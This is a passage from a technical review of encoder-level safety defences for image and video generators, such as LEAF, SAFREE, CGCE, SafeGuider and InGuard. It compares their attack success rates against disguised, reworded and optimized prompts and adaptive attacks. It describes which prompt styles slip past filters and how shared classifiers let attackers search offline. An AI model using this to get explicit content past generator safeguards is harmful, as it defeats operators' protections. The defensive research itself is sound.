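Language models rate disguised prompts less decisively, however. Zhang and colleagues had four models rate how likely a prompt was to have a hidden sexual meaning. Openly sexual prompts scored near 1 and harmless ones near 0, while disguised ones had average scores between 0.2 and 0.7. The researchers conclude that disguised prompts are hard to detect, though a low threshold would have separated many of them from the harmless prompts in that test. The harmless prompts were cleaned-up versions of the openly sexual ones, so the test doesn't show how innocent poems or riddles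 would score.

When almost all prompts are harmless, a filter with a low threshold can block far more harmless prompts than disguised requests. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is a disguised request for an elephant, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would catch 90 disguised requests and block about 2,000 harmless prompts, including descriptions of rhinoceroses and toy elephants. The attacker's task is easier, since one successful wording is enough and failed attempts may have no consequences.

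Operators of video services have more time to check prompts than operators of image services. Liang and colleagues' combined defence took about 17 seconds per prompt on one H100 GPU. That would be a long wait for an image, but a large video model can take minutes to generate a single clip. A video service can therefore use a large language model as its filter, or even run the generator's own encoder a second time, where an image service would often settle for a compact filter.

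## What protection can be built at the text encoder, and does it carry over?

Besides improving the filters around a model, researchers have built defences into the encoding step. They have retrained encoders to be less sensitive to typos, edited the embedding before it reaches the generator, and trained small classifiers to recognize unwanted requests in the embedding. Most tests use image models, so the results below are for images unless stated otherwise.

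### Retraining the encoder to ignore typos

Abad Rocamora and colleagues call their retraining method LEAF. It keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP text encoder, $f_0$, and trains a second copy, $f_\theta$, to give a misspelled caption the embedding that $f_0$ gives the correct one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i} \max_{S_i'} \big\lVert f_0(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i') \big\rVert^2$$

Here $S_i$ is a caption and $S_i'$ is the same caption with one character changed. The maximum selects the most damaging typo for training. If "a panda drinking coffee" becomes "a pznda drinking coffee", the target is still the original encoder's embedding of the correct caption, so the generator should work with the new encoder without retraining.

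Finding the most damaging typo for every caption would take too long, so LEAF uses an approximate search. It tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position that shifts the embedding most, and then tries 50 random characters there. This takes about 3 seconds for 128 captions, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for an earlier search method. Training used 80,000 captions and one graphics card.

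Some typos produce a different word, such as "beer" for "bear", and an encoder trained to ignore them would confuse the two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore barred edits that create new English words. Training with this rule lowered CLIP's accuracy at recognizing objects in photographs from 74.7% to 72.6%, compared with 65.5% without it.

They then put the retrained encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has one CLIP encoder, and SDXL, which has two. For each version, they searched for the character changes that moved that version's own embedding furthest, so the attacker in this test has full access to the retrained encoder. The table shows the CLIP score between the images and the correct captions.

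| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

LEAF lowers scores on correctly spelled prompts by half a point on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a tenth of a point on SDXL. With two characters changed, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 8.5 points with the original encoder and 5.8 with LEAF, about a third less. The embedding displacement fell much further, from 0.67 to 0.27. Li and colleagues found on video that displacement is a poor guide to damage, and this looks like a milder case of the same mismatch. One possible reason is that LEAF's objective stabilizes a single vector for the whole caption, while Stable Diffusion's cross-attention uses a separate vector for every token.

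The search used to test LEAF looks only for character changes that make the picture wrong. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out word-level attacks because swapping a word often changes the meaning. LEAF's results therefore don't show whether it protects against inserted words like "diffuser", and the method has no obvious relevance to paraphrases.

A T5 version would need its own training, with a frozen copy of T5 supplying the targets, and a different way to compare embeddings. Generators that use T5 receive all the token vectors, and "panda" and "pznda" may split into different numbers of tokens, so the two sequences don't line up. Using one similarity score per prompt avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues retrained umT5 on dialect words with a similarity loss of that kind, and Wan still worked on ordinary captions afterwards, which is encouraging. Training would take much more computation,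 because T5-XXL and umT5 are far larger than CLIP. A developer working with a language-model encoder would also have to stabilize the layers that the generator uses, with the system instruction in place.

### Removing a concept from the embedding

SAFREE, which Yoon, Yu and colleagues published in 2025 for both image and video models, edits the text encoder's output without changing its weights. It uses the encoder to turn a list of words for the unwanted concept into vectors, then finds and edits the prompt tokens that carry the concept, much as VideoEraser's first stage does. SAFREE also controls which denoising steps receive the edited embedding. The method requires no training, so in principle moving it to a new encoder only means encoding the word list again.

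Nguyen and Patel (2025) argue in *CGCE* that this projection suits CLIP but not T5. They say CLIP stores different features in roughly separate directions, so one can be subtracted cleanly. T5's vectors point in similar directions and absorb a lot of their context. In the panda sentence, the vectors for "drinking" and "coffee" would keep traces of the animal even after the vector for "panda" was edited. When they made the method project every token, it still removed the concept only partly.

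CGCE (classifier-guided concept erasure) learns what to change. For each concept, a language model writes 1,000 pairs of nearly identical prompts, one without the concept and one with it, such as "a woman praying in a quiet place" and "a woman praying in a church". A small classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart from their embeddings. It compares each prompt token with the concept's name through cross-attention, which also gives every token an importance score $s$.

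If the classifier's probability for the concept is 0.5 or less, the embedding goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise the method moves the embedding $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the probability, and repeats until it falls below the threshold, usually after one or two steps:

$$g = s \odot \nabla_{\varepsilon} f(\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon - \eta\,\frac{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}\, g$$

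Here $f$ is the classifier's output, $\odot$ multiplies each token's gradient by that token's importance, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Suppose the embedding is (3, 4), its second number records how church-like the prompt is, and $g$ points along (0, 1). With $\eta = 1$, the step has length 5, the same as the embedding, and the result is (3, −1).

This scaling matters when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless prompt. Because the formula divides by the length of $g$, a tiny gradient produces as long a step as a large one. This conflicts with Nguyen and Patel's explanation that false alarms do little harm because harmless prompts have tiny gradients. Their measurements still suggest that the harm is modest. Among 30,000 ordinary captions, the CLIP classifier wrongly flagged 2,154, or 7.2%. On those captions the CLIP score fell from 31.8 to 30.7, while a separate measure of image quality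 improved slightly. The T5 classifier wrongly flagged 11.3%, so about one ordinary caption in nine would be edited unnecessarily.

For harmless concepts, CGCE blocked more attacks than SAFREE, but not all of them. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, one published attack method brought back churches in 98% of cases with no defence, 60% with SAFREE and 16% with CGCE. For Van Gogh's style, the rates were 100%, 94% and 24%.

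The main comparison covers explicit imagery. Each attack success rate in the table is an unweighted average over five prompt collections, calculated from the published rates. Infinity is an image generator that does not use diffusion.

| Image model | Text encoder | No defence | SAFREE | CGCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 71% | 44% | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | two CLIP encoders and T5 | 52% | 31% | 5% |
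| Infinity-2B | T5 | 65% | 39% | 4% |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5 | 67% | 63% | 4% |

SAFREE nearly fails on FLUX.1, as Nguyen and Patel say. T5's geometry can't be the whole explanation, because SAFREE removed about 41% of successful attacks on Infinity, whose only encoder is a T5, and 38% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has only CLIP. Part of the explanation is probably that FLUX.1 doesn't support negative prompting. When Nguyen and Patel switched off negative prompting on Stable Diffusion 3, the average attack success rate under SAFREE rose from 31% to 47%, close to the undefended rate of 52%.

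CGCE also blocked most long indirect descriptions, which are closer to the paraphrase attacks that keyword filters miss. Gemini wrote 100 stories of about 60 words that suggested explicit content without naming it. On FLUX.1, 78% of these prompts succeeded without a defence, 67% with SAFREE and 8% with CGCE. A classifier trained on whole prompts seems to detect meaning that is spread over a sentence, at least for this concept.

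### The same two methods on video models

Nguyen and Patel tested HunyuanVideo, which uses CLIP ViT-L/14 and a Llama-based multimodal model, and two sizes of CogVideoX, which use T5-XXL. They measured the share of frames that a detector flagged as explicit on two prompt sets from earlier video research.

| Video model | Set A: none | Set A: SAFREE | Set A: CGCE | Set B: none | Set B: SAFREE | Set B: CGCE |
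|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 59.9% | 29.8% | 6.5% | 21.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 28.1% | 16.4% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 36.4% | 23.6% | 3.0% | 22.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

CGCE had the lowest rate of flagged frames in every comparison. It also beat a method that retrains the generator, which left 9.2% of HunyuanVideo's frames flagged on set A. SAFREE's results again showed no consistent pattern by encoder. On CogVideoX-5B, it cut flagged frames by only 35% on set A but by 95% on set B, so the choice of prompts mattered more than the use of T5.

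These numbers are weaker evidence about optimized prompts than the image results, because the video test leaves out the adversarial collections that Nguyen and Patel used on images. They also measured ordinary prompts only on an image model, so the effect on normal videos is unknown. It could differ, because an edit that leaves a still picture intact might disturb motion.

The image and video tests both use published prompts and attack methods that were not designed to get past CGCE's classifier. An attacker with access to the classifier could use its output to guide the search, and CGCE's low rates in these tests do not measure how well it would withstand such an attack.

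### Spotting an unwanted request in the embedding

A defence can also check the embedding without changing it. *SafeGuider* trains a three-layer network to score a prompt's safety from CLIP's embedding of the end marker, which summarizes the whole prompt. The data were 9,275 image captions and 10,585 attack prompts, with about a fifth held back for testing.

Strings optimized by automated search were the easiest to detect. On a measure of distance between groups of prompts in the embedding space, where 0 means identical distributions, optimized strings scored 0.99 against ordinary captions, while prompts that replace explicit terms with milder words scored 0.50. The classifier missed at most 1.1% of the optimized strings in any collection, but up to 5.5% of the reworded prompts. An encoder-level detector is therefore weaker against reworded prompts, which should transfer best between encoders,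 than against optimized strings, which transfer worst.

If the safety score is low, SafeGuider can search for tokens to drop, rather than block the prompt, until the embedding scores as safe while staying similar to the original. This search added about 12 seconds to a 65-second image generation, a delay that would matter less for video.

SafeGuider's classifier flagged only 0.15% of 2,000 ordinary captions, far below CGCE's 7% to 11%, but the comparison may overstate SafeGuider's advantage. Its harmless examples were mostly image captions and its unsafe ones came from attack collections, so the network could have partly learned to separate two styles of writing. Ordinary users often write prompts in the style of the attack collections, with artists' names and lists of visual effects. CGCE's nearly identical pairs make it much harder for a classifier to rely on writing style.

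SafeGuider also tests an attacker who knows the defence. With full access to both the image model and the classifier, the best adapted attack raised the success rate from 0.46% to 1.84%. The attack's two aims conflicted, because making a prompt's embedding look safe usually removed the meaning that produced the forbidden picture. This is the strongest result against an adaptive attack among these defences, but it covers only one prompt collection on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only an adapted token search. The classifier misses more of the requests that people reword by hand. If each wording had an independent 5.5% chance of passing, there would be a 68% chance that at least one of 20 wordings passed, though the resulting picture might not show what the person wanted.

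*InGuard* applies the same idea to newer image models whose encoders are language models. It averages the token vectors, and a small network grades the result for several kinds of content. The researchers trained one network per image model. A grade in the middle range sends the prompt to an editing step called SAGE, a variant of SAFREE. In SAFREE, a token just below the threshold keeps its vector and a token just above it gets the fully projected one. SAGE mixes the two:

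$$\tilde{p}_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat{p}_i$$

where $p_i$ is the original vector, $\hat{p}_i$ is the projected one, and $\gamma_i$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the token's score increases. At the threshold it is exactly 0.5.

The table compares the two steps. False alarms are harmless prompts that the classifier flagged. The last two columns give the share of unsafe pictures that became safe after the edit.

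| Image model | Text encoder | False alarms | SAFREE edit | SAGE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3-4B | 6.6% | 49% | 67% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.0% | 47% | 56% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 | 4.9% | 21% | 30% |
| FLUX.2-klein | Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 58% | 68% |
| InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 | 3.8% | 29% | 54% |

Detection works about equally well with every encoder here, with 93.0% to 93.8% accuracy in grading sexual content. Editing results vary far more, from 30% to 68% for SAGE. An edit has to change a particular generator's output, while a detector only has to find the information in the embedding.

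SAGE altered 1.2% to 7.5% of the harmless pictures in the flagged group, and SAFREE altered 2.6% to 10%. The complete system, which also checks the unfinished picture during generation, blocked or changed 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests. A conventional pair of external filters with about the same safety blocked or changed 9.3% to 10.6%. The InGuard paper leaves robustness to adversarial rewording and an extension to video for future work.

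### Why a fitted defence stays with its encoder

Each of these defences contains numbers fitted to one encoder's vectors, and those numbers are meaningless for another encoder, even one that represents language equally well.

Suppose that encoder A gives "panda" the vector (0.2, 1.0) and "cafe" the vector (0.9, 0.1). A panda detector that uses only the second number scores the panda at 1.0 and the cafe at 0.1. Encoder B is a copy of A with every vector turned by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. The similarities between words stay the same, but "panda" is now (−1.0, 0.2) and "cafe" is (−0.1, 0.9), so the same detector, applied to B, flags the cafe and misses the panda. Training doesn't favor one orientation over another, and real encoders differ by much more than a rotation.

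A classifier trained on one text encoder's embeddings can't run on another's if the vectors have different lengths, as they do in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Nguyen and Patel write that one classifier trained on CLIP embeddings can protect both models, which makes sense if they mean the method, with a separate classifier trained for each model. T5-XXL and HunyuanVideo's language model both output vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a classifier trained on one would run on the other without an error but return meaningless scores.

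SafeGuider's existing classifier worked directly on the CLIP encoder that FLUX.1 shares with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For FLUX.1's other encoder, T5-XXL, the researchers compressed the output from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and trained a new classifier. The success rates of two prompt collections then fell from 65% to 6% and from 96% to 0.4%.

Developers can reuse text data such as CGCE's prompt pairs, SAFREE's word lists and InGuard's graded prompts with any encoder, because the new encoder can simply process the text again. Refitting a small classifier is then quick. Fitting CGCE's took about 440 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Retraining an encoder as large as T5-XXL takes much more computation.

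### One repair for several generators

Models that share a text encoder can share a defense, which reduces the training needed. Nguyen and Patel's T5-XXL classifier can be used with Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and both sizes of CogVideoX, so one training run covers two image models and two video models. It should also work with LTX-Video if Lightricks uses the same version of T5-XXL. LEAF's retrained CLIP ViT-L/14 can be used with both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and a retrained umT5 could similarly be used with both sizes of Wan 2.1.

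Detection carries over with almost no extra work, since a classifier that blocks a prompt requires nothing of the generator. If two models prepare the prompt identically, the classifier also raises the same false alarms on both.

Edits and retrained encoders need testing on each generator. CGCE used the same classifier with a step size of 1.0 on Stable Diffusion 3, 1.5 on FLUX.1 and 2.0 on CogVideoX, so its strength needed tuning for each model. Qwen-Image-2512 and HunyuanImage-2.1 both use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yet InGuard reports that SAGE made 56% of unsafe pictures safe on the first and 30% on the second. HunyuanImage-2.1's extra ByT5 encoder may explain some of that gap, as may differences in the settings and in the pictures each model produced. Still, sharing an encoder doesn't guarantee that the same kind of edit works equally well.

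A defense is harder to carry over to HunyuanVideo because the model encodes prompts with both CLIP and a language model. CGCE needed a separate classifier for each. Using LEAF's encoder in HunyuanVideo would make the CLIP summary vector more stable under typos, since LEAF trains that kind of vector, but typos would still get through the language model. CLIP also cuts off long prompts, so a detector that reads only CLIP's end marker would miss unwanted content past the cutoff. Any edited vector from the language model must still pass through the token refiner, which Tencent trained on unedited vectors.

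Models that share a protection also share its failures. A prompt that gets past the T5-XXL classifier on CogVideoX gets past it on every other model that uses the same classifier, and an attacker can search for such a prompt without generating any video. Whether the prompt then produces the unwanted content still depends on each generator.
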